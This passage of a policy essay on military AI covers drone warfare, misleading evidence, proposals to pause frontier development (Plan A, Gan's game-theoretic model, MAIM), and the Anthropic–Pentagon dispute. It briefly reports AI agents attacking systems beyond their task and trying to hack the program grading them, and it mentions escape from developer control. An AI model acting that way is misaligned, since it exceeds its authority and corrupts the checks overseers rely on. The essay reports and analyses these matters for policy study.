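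AI may also have widened the war in Ukraine. A Hornet drone can fly more than 200 kilometres, and cheap guidance that survives jamming makes it practical to attack supply convoys far behind the front. President Zelensky said in May 2026 that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres. But Ukraine's leaders already wanted to hit such targets, and the drones gave them a cheaper way.

These wars are a poor test of whether AI can push a crisis into war. In each, somebody had already decided to fight, and none was a standoff between two nuclear powers trying to avoid war. A crisis that software nearly turned into a war, or helped to calm, might never become public. The 1983 alarm, for example, stayed secret for years.

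### How the evidence misleads

Figures can change as news reports repeat them. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets and that US forces had struck roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The same outlet's later article on the school gave roughly 1,000 as the number of targets the system had suggested. The only safe remedy is to trace a figure to its original source and check what that source was counting.

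An accurate figure can also be applied to the wrong task. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The data, which became public in 2024, measure image recognition, not the error rate of the 2026 target lists. They could not have been used to predict what happened at Minab, which did not require the software to misread an image.

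*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which anonymous officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline mentions only AI and attributes the claim to the Pentagon, which had published no such finding. Anonymous officials often know more than anyone willing to speak publicly, but they may also want to protect the programme by blaming human error, or the staff by blaming the software.

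Some accounts of AI in war describe weapons that people controlled remotely or that have not been shown to use AI. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, but CSIS notes that people were steering the machines remotely. Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, similarly counts drones in general as autonomous weapons and describes attacks in Sudan that killed at least 19 people in one weekend, without evidence that AI guided any of them. Reuters (2026) lists Sudan among the wars in which forces have used AI-assisted weapons but gives no example, so until someone documents one, Sudan provides evidence about drones rather than about AI.

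Even the armed force that carried out a strike sometimes says it cannot tell whether AI was involved. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to find them. The US military later accepted that the strikes had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed him, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. If that is true, no later inquiry can find out either. A state that wants to show a court or a worried rival what its software did therefore has to record it at the time.

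## Deciding whether to slow development

When an armed force cannot tell afterwards what its own software did, an obvious remedy is to field such software more slowly. Governments hesitate to do this because their rivals may not wait. The public debate is confusing partly because people who want to "slow AI" want to slow different things, and a measure that slows one may not affect the others.

### Frontier models, weapons and deployment

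Technology firms build frontier models mainly for civilian customers. Slowing that work would delay any military uses the next models make possible, but it would not stop the use of AI-guided drones already deployed in Ukraine.

Adapting AI for weapons means connecting it to sensors, target databases and launchers, which can have large effects even when the model stays the same. The Pentagon reportedly multiplied the number of targets Maven could process by adding existing language models to it, and only a limit on adaptation could have prevented that increase.

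A government can also finish developing a weapon but delay deployment until it has completed the tests, training and legal review. This way of slowing down sacrifices the least military readiness, because the weapon is still available in an emergency. For the same reason, it reassures a rival less.

Early calls for a moratorium on autonomous weapons concerned adapting technology for military use and deploying it. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked each state to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on rules for them. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The best-known letter of 2023 instead called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.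 None of these calls led to an international moratorium.

The value of slowing down also depends on whether a state's rivals slow down too. A state that delays a badly tested drone may benefit even if no other state does the same, since the drone might have hit its own troops. But if a state is the only one to stop improving its frontier models, it gets the safety benefit only until a rival catches up.

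### The case for slowing

Slowing development is worthwhile only if somebody uses the extra time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers now could. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so developers could have learned little from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

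Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should develop for two reasons. AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program grading its performance. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each firm, that firms in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wants development to continue more slowly, and in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

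Amodei does not extend this to weapons. The Decoder reports that in an earlier essay he asked for accountability rules for autonomous weapons and a ban on their domestic use, but not a moratorium. But his argument about time applies to them at least as well. Testing a complete decision-support system with the officers who will use it takes months, and so does a proper legal review. Slower deployment would also give diplomats longer to ban a weapon, as they did with blinding lasers, before armies widely adopt it.

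Slowing development should also reduce the pressure to neglect safety. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a powerful state would not serve its own interests by racing to build AGI first. A race raises the risk of catastrophe and leaves safety researchers too little time to be effective, and the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. The paper argues that cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much less risk. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win the race, that it might not be the United States, and that the winner could still lose control of its AGI.

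Amodei's proposal calls for caution partly because he has a stake in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition between firms makes the dangers worse, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A leading firm's motives don't make its argument wrong, but they are a good reason for somebody else to decide how fast development can safely go.

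### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario known as Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under shared limits, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. According to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it.

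The plan depends on advanced chips because only a few companies can design or make them. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that both governments would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres the other side could audit. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

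Alexander also explains why the plan does not stop development for fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, as New START did. The hidden chips also become more dangerous with time, because better chips and methods would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few scattered machines that no inspector could find. In *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, Larsen (2026) admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

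Even full compliance with Plan A would leave much of military AI unrestricted. The plan would still allow models as good as the best human experts, which would be far more useful to a targeting staff than those in Maven today. Negotiators concerned mainly with weapons would still need separate limits on adapting and deploying models for military use.

### The case against slowing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject any agreed limits with China. They expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and agencies would make the United States comply. They consider verification close to impossible because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They advise denying China and its allies chips, software and expertise,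 and going "as quickly as possible".

Their argument about incentives is stronger than their argument about verification. China is behind in models and chips, so a rule that slows everyone would help it. Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is losing, so he thinks it might agree to Plan A. Whether the United States should want a tie depends on how much it values its lead and how likely it thinks the race is to end badly for both countries.

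On verification, Dodge and Hochberg say that neither computing power nor electricity is amenable to inspection. Yet denying China advanced chips also requires tracking where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe current enforcement as leaky. If American officials could track chips well enough to deny them to China, they could also count many of them. The objection is stronger for chips that China makes itself, which foreign inspectors could count only with China's permission.

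They also cite the Versailles treaty, whose other parties knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing. This suggests they lacked the will to enforce the treaty, which better inspection would not have changed. Dishonest rivals do not cause every failure, however. The Toda Peace Institute notes that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft text.

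Many people who want safer AI oppose stopping development unilaterally. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against the idea that a responsible company or country must stop whatever its rivals do. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants the leaders to continue development, then use their lead for safety research at the last moment, when the models are most informative. They would have only as many months for this research as they were ahead of their rivals.

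Political leaders tend to emphasise the lead itself. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chips so that democracies can establish a commanding lead over China by 2028, and Amodei's sequel combines talks with China on safety with continued export controls. On this view, a lead gives the United States room for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. The security dilemma suggests that Chinese officials would see such a lead as preparation for dominance, even if American officials regarded it as room for caution.

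Slowing development also means forgoing some of AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and said that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. In war, the loss can be immediate. A moratorium on all AI-guided weapons would have included the defensive interceptors that Ukraine uses against Shahed drones.

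### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most exact account of when a pause between two leading powers would hold. Its model covers frontier AI and does not include weapons. The inputs are illustrative. Gan took several from the AI Futures Project and chose others without evidence, including the value each government places on winning. The results, given in months, apply only to that example and do not forecast how long any treaty would last, but the reasoning behind them is useful.

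Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops alone. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader's progress. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. In the simplest version of the model, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead therefore lasts longer than six months. In Gan's example it lasts 12. That figure is itself an assumption from the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it and concluded that diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

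Now suppose that both countries stop improving their models and continue their safety research. The gap between them stays the same. But computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in the example, so a country that breaks the agreement later has more of it to cheat with and catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings per month) |
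|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from comparing the payoffs of complying and cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time, and 1.0 in an open race. (A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, so the payoffs without monitoring are those of a prisoner's dilemma.) If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability *q*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Complying has the higher payoff once *q* exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Inspectors who make an average of *m* findings a month have a 1 − *e*^(−*mw*) chance of making at least one within *w* months, so reaching 32 per cent requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.

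Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, and monitoring costs it 27 times the number of findings per month, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. At that rate, inspectors need a window of 0.383/(1.5/27) = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

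Gan then changes one input at a time. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, compliance becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Each country has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so the pause holds through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead lets the pause hold through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because the example's pause is due to end at month 36, and a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before then.

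How long the pause holds depends most on growth in computing power and the cost of monitoring. If computing power doubles every three months, the pause holds only through month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never becomes worthwhile. The pause also ends sooner if the leader is slow to react. When the leader needs two months to restart its own research, the pause holds through month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The much-debated speed of AI progress under a full race has little effect, since doubling the time that the final stretch takes changes the end date by less than a week.

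The result also depends on one country being clearly ahead. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is too soon for a pause to begin at the original monitoring cost, though one could begin at half that cost. If two countries have equal capabilities, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so a pause can work only if a small lead is not enough to win.

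Gan already identifies the assumption I would otherwise question most, which is that a follower wins something decisive by passing a paused leader. In the same example, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. Being overtaken is dangerous only if the rival can use a temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or against nuclear forces. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike also apply here.

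The threat to restart also has to be believable, and the Versailles powers had a similar problem with their threats. The governments in Gan's analysis perceive milder risks than the underlying scenario contains. Under the scenario's own risks, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, so a leader that caught its rival cheating early would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the rival would know this. Racing becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and the pause then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

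Deterrence in this sense is also a low standard. A 32 per cent chance of being caught removes the expected gain from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To catch nine cheats in ten at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, so the model leaves out the risk that a false alarm ends a working agreement.

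Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far beyond any date in the example, but the two conflict less than they seem to. In Gan's model, computing power grows throughout the pause and a cheat can use it, whereas Plan A would put nearly all chips under joint control. If the computing power available to a secret programme did not grow, the window in Gan's model would not shrink. Negotiators of a long pause therefore have good reason to limit the supply of chips as well as their use.

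The same reasoning, though not the same numbers, applies to weapons. Suppose two states agree not to let their drones choose targets, but both keep building drones. Neither breaks the agreement, but with each month a software update could make a larger force autonomous, and the other side would have less time to respond.

### Threatening sabotage instead

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreed pause. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states are deterred from seeking dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and could end by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because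 such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

MAIM requires no treaty, and it might restrain a government that refuses to negotiate. Its critics doubt it would be stable. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states may not see a rival's progress clearly enough, so they could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are open to some deterrence but, according to Gan, note that technological advances can make it temporary.

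A state with a second-strike capability can wait, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival's project succeeds. This makes waiting dangerous, so a doubtful warning becomes a reason to strike. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. Gan's arithmetic gives the first point some support, since even a one-in-three chance of discovery can deter if the penalty is large enough. But mistakes are much more dangerous under MAIM, because a government that wrongly suspects cheating may attack another country, whereas under Gan's agreement it restarts its research.

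The two approaches can overlap. Under Plan A, countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an agreement that also lets them see what the others are doing. This makes them less likely to threaten sabotage based on a guess. Neither approach helps much with drones or targeting software, which armed forces can copy and spread across thousands of machines.

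### When each choice is defensible

Delaying only deployment is the easiest choice to defend. It makes sense when a failure would hurt the state's own forces or nearby civilians, an older weapon can be used instead, and no rival could win the contest during the delay. It is much harder to defend when a country is under attack and the new system would protect its cities. If commanders keep issuing emergency waivers, the delay has little practical effect. The delay has gone on too long if they record losses that the new system would probably have prevented.

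The leading country can reasonably slow its frontier models alone if it has specific safety work to do and slows for less time than its rival needs to catch up. In Gan's example the limit is twelve months, and a leader that used all of it would have no time left to react. The benefit also depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a 12-month pause by the leader cuts the chance of catastrophe in the model from 80 to 29 per cent. If it cannot, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 per cent. The leader should resume sooner if the gap is closing faster than expected or if its researchers are not using the time for safety work.

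A joint slowdown is defensible when each government prefers mutual restraint to a race, inspectors can report cheating in time for the other governments to respond, and those governments would actually do so. If any of these conditions is missing, Dodge and Hochberg's objection is a good one. The parties should set review dates before the slowdown begins and shorten the time allowed for detecting cheating as computing power grows. Warning signs would include unexplained purchases of chips or electricity, or a rehearsal in which restarting development took longer than the agreement assumed.

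A state can reasonably refuse to slow development if its rival would race regardless and falling behind would expose the state to attack or coercion. Evidence that the rival had kept smaller commitments, even when doing so put it at a disadvantage, would weaken that case. A sound reason to speed up research still does not justify deploying untested weapons.

Threatening sabotage is defensible only if the state making the threat can identify the target project with confidence and stop it without starting a larger war. The rival must also know in advance what would provoke an attack and have a quick way to show that a suspicion is mistaken. If the rival responds by hiding its data centres or moving them underground, the threat makes the next warning harder to judge.

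## Involving technology firms early

Every option for slowing development depends partly on private firms, because they build most of the models that armed forces adapt. Fujimoto and Benz list this as one of the main differences between military AI and nuclear weapons, whose development governments led. A negotiator who wants a rule on human approval of strikes has to know what the software can record and what it would cost to change, and many of the people who know this work for the suppliers.

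It is best to consult technology firms before a system enters service, because changes are harder to make afterwards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot update its model Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. On 5 March 2026, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of 11 September, the Pentagon was still moving its classified work elsewhere and expected to finish by October. Lawsuits may also have affected the pace.

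### What the chemical industry did

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the most useful precedent. Its negotiators also faced a technology with civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The treaty would have been easy to evade if it ignored civilian factories, but covering them would send foreign inspectors into plants full of trade secrets.

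Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention consulted the chemical industry while they were still writing the treaty. Trade associations advised them during the 1980s, and in 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where governments and chemical firms discussed the planned ban. Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with materials from Western companies against Iran, and manufacturers helped because they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas.

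Governments also held trial inspections at working plants before the treaty was finished. Teams tested the draft procedures by examining production records and walking through the plant to see where the rules failed or exposed a secret. The final treaty sorts chemicals into three lists by risk, sets quantities above which a plant must report its activity, and has an annex on confidentiality. During a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand of another at short notice, the site may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must then show compliance in other ways. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the main American chemical association lobbied for it. The association's members would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined.

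The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Most chemical firms earned nothing from chemical weapons, so a ban meant little more for them than inspections and paperwork. AI firms sell directly to armed forces and can lose a large customer if military use is limited. Many armies had also decided they could do without chemical weapons when the treaty banned them, but no major army has decided this about AI.

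AI is also harder to inspect than chemical weapons. A laboratory can identify a banned chemical from a sample, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent measurement, and that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not mature enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive. They say efforts to verify the Biological Weapons Convention failed because so many governments and firms were involved, research skills had spread so widely, and most of the technology also had peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

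Trial inspections would still be worth copying. A firm and an armed force could load an old targeting program with invented data and let foreign inspectors try to establish whether a person had approved each simulated strike. Before any government signed an agreement, the participants would learn which records can establish this and which secrets those records reveal.

### Safety frameworks and military customers

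Firms already publish some rules for their most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

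A typical framework covers a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack or escaping its developers' control. The firm tests for these abilities as it develops a model. When a model approaches a threshold, the firm has to add safeguards. These might include filters on users' requests and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

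These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI make a similar commitment. But firms still set most of the thresholds and can revise them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance. Fujimoto and Benz object that current commitments rely on firms to verify their own compliance, and argue that this is inadequate for military use.

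The frameworks cover military customers only indirectly. A model sold to an army may have passed the same tests as the public version, but those tests mainly concern terrorists, criminals and loss of control. They do not show whether an army's software can tell a school from a naval building. Companies usually set limits on what customers may do in a separate usage policy. Anthropic had a version of its policy for the Pentagon, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

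Some technical safeguards also differ for military customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has a system that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The government version only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

European law leaves a similar gap. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a firm also sells its model to civilians, the Act covers the civilian product but not a targeting system that an army builds from the same model.

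### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked the firm to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

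Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to undisputed testimony, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

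After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the firm. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* notes that, as of September 2026, no other American company had received the designation.

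The Pentagon mainly argues that an armed force cannot depend on a supplier that might object during an operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a government lawyer, Sharon Swingle, called Anthropic's demand "an operational veto" and warned that the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about.

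Anthropic replies that once it has delivered a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down, so its limits exist only in the contract. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael mentioned, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. During the lawsuit, the government shifted its argument from interference with a deployed model to the risk that Anthropic would sabotage a future version.

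The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the day after the designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a new contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but found the much broader penalties unlawful.

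On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the firm's views on regulation. The ruling keeps Claude out of military systems, although Lin had set aside the first designation and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

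On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

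Part of this dispute was about whether Claude was ready for a particular task, and better tests could have helped settle that. The contract could have prohibited lethal autonomous warfare until a model passed a test both sides had agreed on in advance. The Pentagon would have known what would lift the limit, and Anthropic would have had to say how reliable the model needed to be. No test could have settled the disagreement about surveillance or about who should have the final say.

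### What other firms accepted

Hegseth had already told officials in January to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the break with Anthropic. The terms it published allow all lawful purposes but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software. It maintains that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If that were wrong, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its own policy.

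In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He is a competitor, so this is weak evidence about how well the measures work, but the published terms of OpenAI's deal leave more of the decision to the government than Anthropic's did.

Google has changed its position the most. After employees protested in 2018 against its work on Project Maven, the forerunner of today's targeting system, it promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. Press reports in April 2026 said it had agreed to classified use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. The reported wording discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto.

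Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. These rules would be useful in a military system, but they concern how the model behaves, and an obedient model will also help with an unlawful strike if ordered to, unless another rule stops it.

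If one firm refuses to supply AI for a military use, another may supply it instead. Suppliers are in much the same position as states deciding whether to test military AI carefully. Each may prefer that all of them keep a limit, but it loses business if it is the only one that does. A limit on every supplier would remove that disadvantage, and only governments can impose one.

### A framework for military use

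A safety framework written for armed forces would need at least five additions. Most of them respond to problems that the Anthropic dispute exposed.

1. **Permitted uses.** The framework should describe tasks, such as translating intercepted messages or ranking possible targets, because a phrase like "lawful use" leaves too much open. It should also settle who can grant exceptions, and do so before deployment, so that no officer has to telephone a supplier during a battle.

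2. **Testing in realistic conditions.** The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test Claude with prompts that imitate real work. A military framework would extend those tests to the complete system and the officers who will use it, and would set the required score beforehand.

3. **Incident reports.** The armed force has to make these reports, because the supplier cannot see what happened. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, recommends records that let investigators reconstruct an incident, and agreed criteria for suspending a system. Near misses should count, since a bad recommendation that an officer rejected may fool the next one.

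4. **Protection of model weights.** Argüello's list includes control over who can reach the model, protection against corrupted data, and management of updates. If the buyer checks that the installed model is identical to the one it tested, this also helps with the Pentagon's fear of a sabotaged replacement, although testing could still miss a hidden flaw.

5. **Terms for withdrawal.** Both sides need to know how much notice they must give and who keeps the system running meanwhile. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms, while replacing Claude took months. The terms should also cover what happens afterwards. Argüello would have the armed force delete data, cancel credentials and make sure that nobody can reuse the retired model.

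A framework like this can be adopted but have no effect. If a force uses a system thousands of times and reports no incidents, it is probably failing to record them. It is also a bad sign if the list of permitted uses grows after every operation without new tests.

### Procurement contracts as a lever

Procurement contracts can make such a framework binding without a new treaty. States are changing how they buy military AI in order to adopt it faster, and a 2026 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argues that they should use these changes to carry out their legal duties and their promises about responsible AI. According to a summary published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, procurement is the stage at which states conduct legal reviews, check that a system performs as it should and specify how people and machines will work together.

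The buyer has the most leverage before it signs. Afterwards, its staff have learned the system and its other software may depend on it. Argüello warns that a state may think it is buying an ability when it is "importing dependency", and would have buyers ask:

- which country's laws bind the supplier, and what they could force it to do;
- whether the supplier or its subcontractors keep any access to the data;
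- who controls remote updates and the cloud service;
- whether the buyer may audit the system, and how it can end the contract.

These questions matter most to the many states that will buy military AI because they cannot build it. A small country alone has little power over a large supplier. Argüello proposes model contract clauses that states could share. If enough buyers insisted on the same clauses, a supplier would find it harder to refuse them.

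Procurement can also weaken oversight. Hegseth used it to remove suppliers' limits, and a government in a hurry can sign away its own right to audit. Legislators can check contracts for this. It is a warning sign if audit rights disappear at renewal or if the buyer never uses them.

### Sales, elections and secrecy

Firms that help to write rules may write them to suit their own products. A large supplier might propose tests that smaller competitors cannot afford, or ask for an exemption that fits its best-selling system. Even refusing to sell can be good for business. When the appeals court denied Anthropic's emergency request in April, it noted evidence that the firm had gained from the dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the court citing Amodei's message to staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that they were second in the App Store. But Anthropic also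 told the California court that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It is hard to infer the motives of Anthropic or its competitors from the positions they take.

The chemical talks suggest that firms should supply facts and take part in trials, while governments make the decisions. Negotiators should worry if a proposed rule closely matches one supplier's existing product, or if independent engineers cannot reproduce the cost estimates behind an exemption.

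The democratic objection is harder to answer, because voters can remove a government that makes bad defence decisions but not the head of a technology firm. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, arguing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues, more practically, that a force cannot plan properly when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

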